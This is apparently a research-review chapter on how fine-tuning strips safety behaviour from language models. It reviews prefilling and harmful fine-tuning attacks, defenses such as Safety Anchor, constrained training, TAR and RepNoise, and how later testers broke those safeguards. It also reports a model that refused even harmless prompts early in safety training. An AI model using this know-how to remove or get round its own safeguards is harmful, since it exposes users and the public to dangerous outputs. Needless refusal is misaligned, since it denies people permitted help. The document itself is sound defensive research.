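Harmful fine-tuning also leaves intact much of the information that distinguishes harmful from benign prompts. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on an aligned model's hidden states at the last token of 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts, then applied it unchanged to the same model after harmful fine-tuning. Across the six models and four depths in each, the probe's AUROC (the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random benign one) was between 0.750 and 0.995.

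Most of the separation comes from pretraining and from the vocabulary of the prompts, and safety training adds little to it. Three base models, which never had safety training, separated the same prompts with scores of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for their aligned versions. A classifier based only on which words each prompt contained reached about 0.84. The separation therefore does not establish that the model still represents what it should refuse and has only stopped acting on it.

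There is no reason to expect harmful fine-tuning to erase this information. The training loss depends only on the target replies, and a model has to represent what a request is about, such as poison, whether it complies or refuses. Representations that remain separable after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence that the model is still safe.

The base-model result also corrects Li and colleagues' conclusion, in their study of safety layers, that safety training creates the ability to tell malicious prompts from ordinary ones. They based this on finding no gap between the two kinds of prompt in base models. But they measured the average angle between whole hidden states, which can miss a direction that accounts for little of the variation and still separates the prompts well. A probe can find such a direction. The gap they measured after safety training may have appeared because training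 amplified an existing distinction or connected it to refusal.

A probe that detects harm accurately doesn't locate refusal either. Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 1,024 attention heads, the units within its attention layers, and more than half of the probes exceeded 95 percent accuracy. Pruning the heads with the most accurate probes removed safety less effectively than deleting the sparse weights, for the same loss of general ability.

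A provider could still use this information to flag harmful prompts. In the damaged models, the probe ranked prompts in roughly the right order, but the scores had shifted, so the original cutoff between harmful and benign often failed. Resetting the cutoff using only benign prompts raised average accuracy on new prompts from 60 to 71 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. That accuracy is modest, and detecting a harmful prompt does not make the model refuse it.

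### Constraining the last hidden state

If training can bypass any protected layer by changing a later one, a defender might constrain the last layer, since no layer follows it. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Safety Anchor*. They attribute the failure of earlier defenses to redundancy, meaning that a large network has so many weights that training can obey almost any restriction and still find another way to produce harmful replies.

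Two of their experiments tested whether limiting how far a model moves, as some defenses do, preserves safety. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful data with a penalty on the distance from its original weights. Between steps 60 and 600 the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. Ordinary training on film reviews moved the weights more than twice as far. A similar penalty on changes in the hidden states, which Vaccine is meant to withstand, failed in the same way. Keeping the weights close to their original values had preserved much of the safety behavior in the tests of Lisa, but there are evidently harmful models as well as safe ones within that distance, and training on purely harmful data will reach them.

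A third experiment tightly restricted the update to each weight matrix. The update had the form ΔW = BAᵀ, where A was a fixed random vector and training could change only the vector B. In eight runs with different random vectors, the harmful score always exceeded 65, and the updates were nearly perpendicular to one another. Lu and colleagues conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in the weights.

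The perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it looks. Multiplying two such updates entry by entry and adding up the products gives

(Bᵢ · Bⱼ)(Aᵢ · Aⱼ)

For any two random vectors of this dimension, the second factor is close to zero relative to their lengths, so the updates would be nearly perpendicular even if all eight runs had learned the same B. B sets the direction the update moves the layer's output, so eight different changes to the weights could have the same effect on the hidden state. Redundancy in the weights is therefore compatible with a narrow refusal mechanism that many different updates can switch off.

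Lu and colleagues' defense works on the final hidden state h at the last token of the prompt. The model scores each possible next token t by

score(t) = h · wₜ

where wₜ is a fixed vector for that token. Whatever happens in earlier layers, the first token of the reply depends on h alone. Before the customer's training, the provider runs a few harmful prompts, called anchors, through the aligned model and stores the resulting states h_ref. Training then minimizes

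task loss + λ · (average over the anchors of ‖h − h_ref‖²)

with λ set to 50 and eight anchors in the main experiments. The penalty pulls the model's final state on each anchor back toward the state that led the aligned model to refuse.

On Llama-3.1-8B, with 10 percent harmful data, the average harmful score across four customer tasks was 5.7 with this defense, compared with 70.7 with no defense, 52.5 with Lisa and 62.3 with Booster. Average task performance was about 78 percent, the same as without a defense. When the harmful share rose to 30 percent, the harmful score stayed below 10 on Llama and Qwen and reached 10.3 on Gemma. In the film-review test, a single anchor lowered the harmful score from 67.8 to about 6.

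Moving the penalty to other layers paralleled the freezing experiments. The harmful score was 76.8 with the penalty at layer 2, declined gradually to 55.9 at layer 30, and dropped to 5.8 at the final layer. When the penalty constrains an intermediate state, fine-tuning can still change the later layers to undo the constraint, just as it can change the upper layers to stop using the output of frozen lower ones.

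This success doesn't mean that safety resides in the last layer, because every behavior of the model passes through the final hidden state. Holding that state fixed on harmful prompts also fixes the start of the answer, so the method resembles replaying safety data, with stored states instead of written refusals. The fact that one anchor protects against so many other harmful requests is more informative. In the aligned model, the final states for harmful prompts lay close together, at an average squared distance of about 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for benign prompts. That would fit a shared refusal signal near the output, which either a small mechanism or a broad character could produce. However, the benign prompts were all film reviews to classify, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between that task and answering a question.

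Lu and colleagues tested their defense under fairly demanding conditions, including 50 passes over the data and a backdoor with a trigger word. With the trigger present, the harmful score was 4.7, against 65.7 without a defense. But none of these attacks used training data designed to get around the anchors. The obvious gap is that the penalty directly constrains only the first token of the reply. It affects the rest indirectly, through what follows from that token and through whatever else training on the anchors preserves. A test aimed at this gap would use data in which the harmful content comes later in the reply.

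## Is safety confined to the first few words of a reply, and can training spread it?

Lu and colleagues' penalty directly constrains only the first token of a reply, yet it stopped most ordinary attacks. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) explain this by arguing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. They propose a location in the text rather than in the network, since every layer helps to produce every token. Qi also led the 2023 attack study, and the newer paper first appeared in June 2024.

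### Comparing an aligned model with its base model

To see where the two kinds of model differ, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers to harmful questions. They took the 330 test instructions from the 2023 study and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. Then they fed each answer, one token at a time, to an aligned model and to its base model. At each position k they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token:

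D(k) = Σᵥ p_aligned(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) · log [ p_aligned(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ]

Here x is the instruction, y is the harmful answer, and the sum is over every possible next token v. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer has begun, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

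This makes aligned models vulnerable to prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the opening of the reply and the model continues it. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful replies when it wrote its own opening, but it gave them 42.1 percent of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and 57.0 percent of the time when 40 were.

In the reverse experiment, Qi and colleagues started base models' replies with the few phrases that aligned models tend to use when refusing. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 percent of the harmful instructions. Starting the Llama-2 base model's replies with "I cannot" reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6 to 16.4 percent, and "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2.1 percent. For the Gemma base model, the same two openings reduced the share from 85.4 percent to 8.7 and 1.0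 percent, respectively. Base models learn in pretraining that compliance rarely follows a refusal in ordinary text, so safety training could achieve most of its measurable effect by making a few opening words more likely.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model safe behavior beyond the first few words of a reply. People who write example replies don't start helping with a crime and then stop. Reinforcement learning scores only replies the model produces, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful continuation to penalize.

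The evidence for shallow alignment is good, but it is less specific to safety than it first appears. Qi and colleagues mention that Lin and colleagues had already found the same pattern outside safety, with aligned and base models differing less later in a reply. Each token narrows down what can plausibly follow, so any two models with the same pretraining will probably agree more as the reply goes on. The refusal openings also fit the character account, since "I apologize, but I cannot" may indicate what sort of speaker is talking, and the base model would then continue in that speaker's manner.

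A model with shallow refusal can still recognize harm after the first few words of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted, partway through a reply, the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A linear probe on the hidden states at those tokens separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation was clearer in longer replies. The last token of the reply itself gave a much weaker signal. The stronger signal at the inserted tokens is suggestive, but safety training may simply have attached refusal to those tokens because replies begin there.

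### Why fine-tuning overwrites the opening first

An aligned model gives the opening words of a harmful answer a very low probability. Fine-tuning on such answers therefore produces the largest losses and gradients on the first few tokens, and the model's predictions change most there. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its share of harmful replies rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two training steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

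Benign data produces large gradients at the same positions for a different reason. Aligned models often start ordinary answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while a customer's examples usually go straight to the answer. Unlearning the stock phrase may also disturb the refusal openings. After ten steps of fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the share of harmful replies was already 22.1 percent, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5 percent.

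*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a Llama 3.1 model trained for safety with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies. Attack success rose from 0 to 66.96 percent after fine-tuning on 100 everyday instructions, and 5,000 instructions raised it only to 67.88 percent. This suggests that safety is not a thin change that wears away steadily, since fifty times as much data should then have done much more damage.

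### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues then tried to extend safety beyond the first few words with "safety recovery examples." Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbor's locked shed. An ordinary safety example pairs this request with a refusal. In a recovery example, the reply starts to comply and then refuses: "First, wait until your neighbor has gone out. I can't help with this." The model receives the harmful opening as context and trains only on the refusal. Such text is unnatural, so it would seldom appear in ordinary safety data.

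The training minimizes

α · E[ −log p(r | x, h₁…hₖ) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log p(y′ | x′) ]

where E stands for an average over the data, r is the refusal, and h₁…hₖ are the first k tokens of a harmful answer to x. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary safety example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term covers everyday instructions x′ paired with the original model's own answers y′, so that the model changes as little as possible elsewhere. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and used 256 harmful instructions. They had to apply the method to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat, because Meta's alignment data isn't public.

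This training made attacks at the time of use much less successful. The success rate fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent when attackers prefilled five tokens, and from 57.0 to 4.5 percent when they prefilled 40. Attacks that let the model write its own opening also succeeded less often. The rate fell from 36.5 to 18.4 percent for prompts with an automatically optimized suffix, and from 54.9 to 11.3 percent for an attack that samples many replies under different settings and keeps the most harmful. Disguising requests as code still worked 53.5 percent of the time, down from 82.5. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

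### Holding the opening tokens in place

The second method in the paper is separate and has a different purpose. It leaves the aligned model as it is and changes the loss during the customer's fine-tuning, so that the first few tokens can't move far. For a target token yₜ at position t, let

Δₜ = log p_aligned(yₜ) − log p_new(yₜ)

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, and p_new comes from the model in training. The loss at that position is

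(2/βₜ) · log(1 + exp(βₜΔₜ))

The resulting gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight

wₜ = 2 / (1 + exp(−βₜΔₜ))

At the start of training the two models are identical, so Δₜ is 0 and the weight is 1. As the target token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model, Δₜ turns negative and the weight shrinks. If a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is about 0.02 when βₜ is 2, nearly stopping learning on that token, but still 0.89 when βₜ is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, because the constraint has no effect until the model begins to differ from the aligned one.

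Since this constraint acts only during fine-tuning, it can't correct the aligned model's existing weaknesses, such as its vulnerability to prefilling. Qi and colleagues tested the constraint only against fine-tuning. They also took the model trained on recovery examples and fine-tuned it without the constraint. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The backdoor figures are for prompts that contain the trigger.

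| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, gradual start | Recovery examples first, then ordinary training | Constrained training, gradual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 55.2 | 4.6 |
| Obedient identity | 79.5 | 44.8 | 53.9 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 10.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
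| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Training on recovery examples largely protected the model when it was later fine-tuned on benign data, but not when the data was harmful. Although this training had nearly stopped prefilling attacks from working, 55.2 percent of replies were still harmful after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, down from 88.9 percent without it. Even that drop may not have come from extending safety deeper into the reply, because the model had also received extra safety training. Qi and colleagues didn't fine-tune a comparison model trained on the same number of ordinary refusals.

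The constraint worked much better against harmful data. After training on harmful examples, Gemma gave harmful replies 1.9 percent of the time with the constraint and 81.6 percent without it. The constraint reduced task performance only slightly. Summaries scored 50.1, compared with 51.7 after ordinary training, although mathematical accuracy dropped from 41.7 to 37.4 percent. Combining the constraint with recovery examples did not consistently improve results further.

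For benign data, the gradual start provides nearly all of the benefit. After training on summaries, it alone reduced the harmful share from 23.4 to 3.8 percent, while the constraint alone left it at 23.1. A provider could get much of this protection by changing the learning-rate schedule. Against harmful examples, the gradual start alone did nothing, the constraint alone lowered the share to 29.1 percent, and the two together lowered it to 4.6.

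Qi and colleagues also ran a control with β set to 0.1 at every position, and 86.2 percent of replies were harmful after training on harmful examples. That run differed from the successful one only in how it treated the first five tokens, so those tokens matter to this attack. Setting β to 2 everywhere lowered the harmful share to 0.5 percent but also cut mathematical accuracy to 2.1 percent, below the 25.5 percent the model scored before fine-tuning.

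The obedient-identity result bears on the character account because the 2023 attack could have done its damage through either the new persona or the agreeable opening words. Constraining fine-tuning mainly on the first five tokens removed most of the effect, which favors the opening words as the explanation. This isn't decisive, because Qi and colleagues did not check whether the constrained model still took on the obedient identity.

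Constraining the opening may also hide what the model has learned, because later tokens remain almost free to change and a model could learn the harmful content while still opening with a refusal. In these fine-tuning tests, each model wrote its own opening. Prefilling the constrained models' replies would show whether safety behavior had survived beyond the opening. None of the attacks placed harmful content after a safe opening, a gap also present in Lu and colleagues' tests. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may fail against attacks designed to get around them.

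### Later work on depth

Later studies mostly build on the diagnosis and the idea of deeper training, and provide less evidence about the early-token constraint. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that introduces the training examples in stages, and measured how strongly each model suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Across three models, staging raised average suppression at token positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 and improved resistance to prefilling. The depth of safety behavior apparently depends on how training is organized as well as on the examples it uses.

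Restoring safety beyond the first few words of a reply after a customer's fine-tuning looks harder. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes a repair that brought ordinary safety scores back to about their original level. The repaired models did better than ones protected with Vaccine, but prefilling still succeeded 44.5 percent of the time, which a provider testing only direct requests would have missed.

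Other designs make the model reconsider as it writes. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) have the model assess both the request and its own reply so far at each step where necessary, which adds less than 20 percent overhead. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep alignment is necessary for more robust defenses but not sufficient.

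### Does the training method decide where refusal is found?

If a few hundred examples can move refusal deeper into a reply, where refusal sits inside the network may also depend on training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested this by training three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, in three ways. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate good replies. Reasoning-augmented training adds written reasoning before the decision to help or refuse. The third method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

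The researchers extracted a refusal direction from each model using Arditi and colleagues' method. Each kind of training produced a different direction. In all three models, the directions from supervised and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-augmented training. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest between layers 22 and 30 after supervised or preference training, but after reasoning-augmented training its strength rose gradually through the network.

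They also used activation patching to find the components that most affect refusal. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after supervised training, and one late feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) did after reasoning-augmented training. After preference training, the effect was spread over several such blocks. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the largest effect whatever the training method. Where refusal is found therefore depends on both the training method and the starting model.

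Spreading refusal over many components isn't enough to make it robust. In Gemma, components had fairly even effects on refusal after either supervised or preference training. Yet on a set of mostly disguised harmful requests, the supervised model gave harmful replies 31.0 percent of the time, while the preference-trained model never did. Nguyen and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal in the supervised model by steering one attention head, but little changed, probably because the other components compensated. Spreading refusal out makes it harder to break with one edit, but also harder to correct.

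These comparisons aren't fully controlled. ORPO requires a rejected reply for every prompt, so the ORPO models trained on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the others trained on 20,000 examples, four-fifths of them everyday instructions. A reasoning-trained model's refusal direction may also differ partly because the model is about to write a chain of reasoning when it finishes reading a prompt. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the ranking of Gemma's components was unstable after supervised and preference training, but not after reasoning-augmented training. They tested jailbreaks and steering but not harmful fine-tuning, so it is unknown which of the three kinds of refusal would withstand it longest.

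Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, tracked refusal through a single training run on Mistral-7B. The training method, R2D2, keeps a pool of harmful prompts, repeatedly rewrites some of them to defeat the current model, and trains the model to refuse them. At several points, the researchers looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without changing the model's predictions on safe prompts much. The table shows where they found it and how often attacks succeeded, both with a fixed set of prompts and with prompts newly optimized against each version of the model.

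| Training step | Layer of best direction | Attack success, fixed prompts (%) | Attack success, new prompts (%) | Safe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 24 | 0 | not tested | 100 |
| 250 | 0 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 66.4 |
| 500 | 0 | 25.0 | 61.3 | 22.8 |

The early model resisted attacks because it refused everything, and at step 50 it gave no useful answer to any of 60 harmless prompts. As it became more useful, attacks succeeded again, especially the new ones. The best direction moved from a late layer to the first, but the candidate directions remained about as concentrated as before. Lan and colleagues conclude that the training moved control of refusal without adding independent backups.

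But the relocation is hard to interpret. When the researchers removed the three main directions at the chosen layer from the step-500 model, attack success fell from 25 percent to zero and refusals of safe prompts rose from 22.8 to 96.8 percent. Removing the refusal direction had the opposite effect in Arditi and colleagues' experiments. The direction in the first layer therefore seems to have a different function from the earlier one, and the refusal part of its selection score was also much lower. Some late-layer directions may still have distinguished harmful prompts from safe ones but disturbed the safe prompts too much to qualify. The study covers one model and one training run with each method.

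Safety training with LoRA can teach a model to refuse jailbreaks with little loss of general knowledge. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts. With LoRA, the share of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B in one test fell from 18.3 to 0.45 percent, while the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 54.5 to 53.5. Full fine-tuning on the same data lowered attack success to 0.05 percent but cut the knowledge score to 9.3. The researchers observed that models damaged this way often refused innocent questions.

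They explain the difference by comparing directions in the weights. For each weight matrix, they took the eight strongest input directions of the safety update, V_Δ, and of the original weights, V₀, and defined similarity as the largest entry of

V_Δᵀ V₀

It was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA puts safety in a nearly orthogonal subspace, where it doesn't interfere with the model's other abilities.

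A similarity below 0.1 is close to chance. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016. The largest of the 64 values in such a comparison would usually be around 0.04, and the largest across a couple of hundred matrices would be about 0.06. The 0.4 from full fine-tuning is therefore the result that needs explaining. LoRA updates for finance and programming did have higher similarities than the safety update, so refusal training may be distinctive in some way. But V₀ describes the strongest directions of the whole model, not where it computes refusal. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the tests that found no separate linear safety subspace, which compared the updates from alignment and harmful training. It shows that the training method affects which weights change, and that developers can add some safety behavior as a detachable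 part.

The general arrangement of refusal may be common to many models, even though its exact location is largely a product of training. *How Alignment Routes*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined twelve models from six laboratories, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found the same arrangement in each. An attention head in an intermediate layer responds to the content of the request and triggers later heads that strengthen refusal. In larger models, bands of heads in neighboring layers take over both roles. The specific heads differ between laboratories. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, from the same conference, places models on a spectrum from concentrated to distributed refusal and attributes their position to the post-training recipe, not the architecture. Nguyen and colleagues' Qwen results suggest that the starting model also matters.

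### A trait, or a habit with more triggers?

Training a model to refuse at any point in a reply could make refusal part of the assistant's character, or it could teach the same habit at more positions. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues varied the maximum length of the harmful openings in their recovery examples. The table gives the percentage of prefilling attacks that succeeded, by the number of tokens prefilled.

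| Longest opening in training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| 50 tokens | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.8 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

The four trained models used the same data and settings except for the length of these openings, so comparing them is a good test of the effect of depth. The model trained on openings of up to five tokens reliably returned to a safe reply after five tokens, but after 40 it gave a harmful reply about two-fifths of the time. The length of the opening should have mattered much less if the model had learned a general disposition to stop partway through a harmful reply. It seems instead to have learned a habit tied to the token positions covered in training, though this habit does generalize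 to longer openings. Training on openings of up to 25 tokens more than halved the attack's success at 160, and the model trained on up to 100 tokens was nearly as reliable at 160 as at 40.

Teaching a model reasons for refusing might be a better way to produce a trait. Nguyen and colleagues measured both harmful replies and refusals of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, which allows a rough test of this idea. The first column of results covers StrongREJECT requests, most of them in standard jailbreak templates, and the second covers 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. All figures are percentages.

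| Model and training | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 34.3 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama, reasoning | 6.7 | 45.3 | 42.8 |
| Llama, preference | 1.2 | 21.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, supervised | 31.0 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| Gemma, reasoning | 7.9 | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, preference | 0.0 | 3.4 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, supervised | 7.4 | 35.3 | 62.4 |
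| Qwen, reasoning | 4.3 | 36.6 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, preference | 3.8 | 18.8 | 32.0 |

Reasoning-trained models gave fewer harmful replies to the StrongREJECT requests, and fewer needless refusals, than models given supervised training. In Gemma, reasoning training almost eliminated needless refusals, which looks more like judgment than a reflex set off by alarming words. However, the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they could have missed some that a reasoning-trained model worded differently. The improvement also hardly carried over to WildJailbreak, where the difference was less than three points in Llama and Qwen, and a stable disposition should have generalized better.

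A model that can refuse deep into a reply may still depend on a single refusal mechanism. It might use the same internal direction to refuse at token 1 and at token 50, in which case removing that direction at every position would disable both refusals. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, treats lack of depth in the reply and lack of redundancy in the network as two separate weaknesses of current alignment. Its method sometimes removes the refusal direction during safety training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. For Lan and colleagues, real redundancy would mean that the model still refuses harmful requests after one control direction is removed, and that it stays useful. Such redundancy would make refusal harder to remove, but it would still concern only refusal. None of these studies measured whether deeper training also changed the assistant's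 honesty or its concern for the user, as we would expect on the character account.

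## Do tamper-resistant safeguards survive determined retraining?

Redundant refusal mechanisms would be most useful in a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack works. In 2024, researchers made ambitious claims for two tamper-resistant safeguards designed for such models. TAR trains a model against simulated attacks, while RepNoise tries to remove harmful information from every layer. Both did much worse than claimed when other researchers tested them.

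### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) bases TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) on meta-learning, which prepares a model for later training. Meta-learning is usually used to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but TAR uses it to find starting weights from which the model learns harmful tasks badly.

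The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering. Every training step after that has an inner and an outer part. In the inner part, the developer fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, for up to 64 steps, which moves the weights from θ to θ′. A tamper-resistance loss L_TR then measures, on held-out examples, how badly the safeguard has failed at θ′. In the outer part, the developer returns to θ and changes it so that the safeguard would have survived the attack better:

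θ ← θ − η [ λ_TR · average of ∇L_TR(θ′) + λ_retain · ∇L_retain(θ) ]

The average is over several simulated attacks, η is the step size, and the two λs set the balance between resistance and ability.

TAR computes the first gradient at the attacked weights but applies it to the original weights, θ. An exact calculation would also include how changing θ alters the path of the attack, which takes too much computation for a model with 8 billion parameters. Booster takes the same shortcut, but its simulated attack lasts only one step. To save more computation, Tamirisa and colleagues treat intermediate points along one 64-step attack as separate, shorter attacks.

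The last term preserves the model's ability on ordinary text x:

L_retain = (usual training loss on x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h_θ(x) is the model's hidden states and h₀(x) is what they were just after the model received the initial safeguard. Without this term, the developer could make the model highly tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with noise.

### Restricting knowledge

TAR's main use is to restrict knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the model on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge that is related to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself.

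For this use, the initial safeguard pushes the model's hidden states on restricted text toward random vectors. The tamper-resistance loss is the negative of the entropy of the attacked model's next-token predictions,

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum is over every possible next token v. Entropy is highest when the model considers all tokens equally likely, so TAR rewards weights that leave the attacked model with no idea what comes next in a restricted text. Tamirisa and colleagues had also tried simply maximizing the attacker's loss. The model then learned to make that loss jump in the first few steps of an attack, but it stayed low in the later ones.

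The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, where guessing would give 25 percent. The figures after attacks are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. Most of the attacks were 500 steps long. "Best rival" is the lowest score among four other methods of restricting knowledge.

| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best rival after attacks | Other subjects, undefended | Other subjects, TAR |
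|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

In these figures, which come from a revised version of the study, the method resisted attacks far better than its rivals but scored about 11 points lower on general knowledge. The simulated attacks were essential, since with the initial safeguard alone, accuracy on biosecurity rose from 27.3 percent before the test attacks to 61.6 percent after them.

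A second comparison suggests that TAR works by making attacks damage the model. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out the initial safeguard, accuracy on biosecurity was 47.3 percent before the attacks and 35.5 percent after them. Most of these attacks trained the model on biology, so the drop suggests that they damaged it. They also found that where TAR kept accuracy on the restricted subject low after an attack, accuracy on other subjects was low too. They consider this acceptable because they see preserving the model's abilities as the attacker's problem. But it means that a harmless user whose data happens to include restricted material could ruin the model, and that a low score after an attack doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

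### Refusing harmful requests

TAR's second use is meant to make refusal survive fine-tuning, which is closer to the problem the other defenses address. The initial safeguard is Llama-3-8B-Instruct's existing refusal training. The simulated attacks train the model on harmful replies, and the tamper-resistance loss is a DPO loss that rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal over a harmful reply.

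The benefit was small. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on average against the TAR model and 72.5 percent against the original. The defense also made the model less safe before any tampering, when jailbreak prompts succeeded 31.4 percent of the time against the TAR model and 14.7 percent against the original. One possible reason is that Tamirisa and colleagues finished with 100 steps of training on ordinary instructions to restore helpfulness, which can erode refusal. Even after this training, the TAR model scored only 6.3 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 8.1 for the original.

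### Removing harmful representations

RepNoise, short for Representation Noising, is meant to leave an attacker nothing to recover. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that ordinary safety training suppresses harmful representations or routes around them but leaves them in the network, where fine-tuning can quickly bring them back into use. Their training loss has three parts:

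loss = L(harmless text) − β · L(harmful text) + α · (distance of harmful hidden states from random noise)

The first part preserves ordinary ability, and the second makes harmful text improbable. The second part alone might change only the output and leave the information needed to produce harmful replies in earlier layers. The third part therefore pushes the hidden states on harmful text toward random noise at every layer.

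Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7b-chat and then fine-tuned the model on up to 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They measured harmfulness as a classifier's average rating from 0 to 1. Under the strongest attack, the rating rose from 0.05 to 0.73 for the undefended model, to between 0.73 and 0.76 for models with Vaccine, and to only 0.12 for the model with RepNoise. Without the noise term, the same loss gave a rating of 0.77, so in these tests the protection depended on that term.

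RepNoise acts on every layer rather than freezing a few. If earlier defenses had failed only because training could get around the protected region, RepNoise should have held up well.

### Repeating the attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025, first released in December 2024) tested both methods within the limits set by each method's developers. They used the released models and considered only fine-tuning attacks. They did not test TAR's refusal version because its reported benefit was marginal.

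Researchers repeated the original attacks on RepNoise with the same code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples, which the original code had always presented in the same order. Results varied widely across five runs with different random orders. At the two higher learning rates, the worst run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. When the researchers switched to a widely used training library, the attack worked more consistently, and the RepNoise model was as vulnerable as an undefended one.

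TAR failed in a similar way. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of three attacks recovered no biosecurity knowledge and that the third brought accuracy to about 45 percent. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60 percent accuracy, close to the undefended model's level. Tamirisa and colleagues had also found that a LoRA attack largely broke the safeguard, but in their summary they emphasized the average over many attacks, which matters less than the worst case because an attacker needs only one success. Twenty of the 28 attacks in that version of the paper were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology dataset.

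Qi and colleagues investigated why some attacks still failed. The TAR model produced extremely large gradients in the first few training steps, which probably changed the weights so much that the model broke. When the researchers raised the learning rate more gradually and then lowered it again, the problem mostly disappeared and the attack reliably recovered the knowledge. Part of TAR's resistance thus came from making the start of training unstable, which is close to the behavior its developers had tried to avoid by using entropy.

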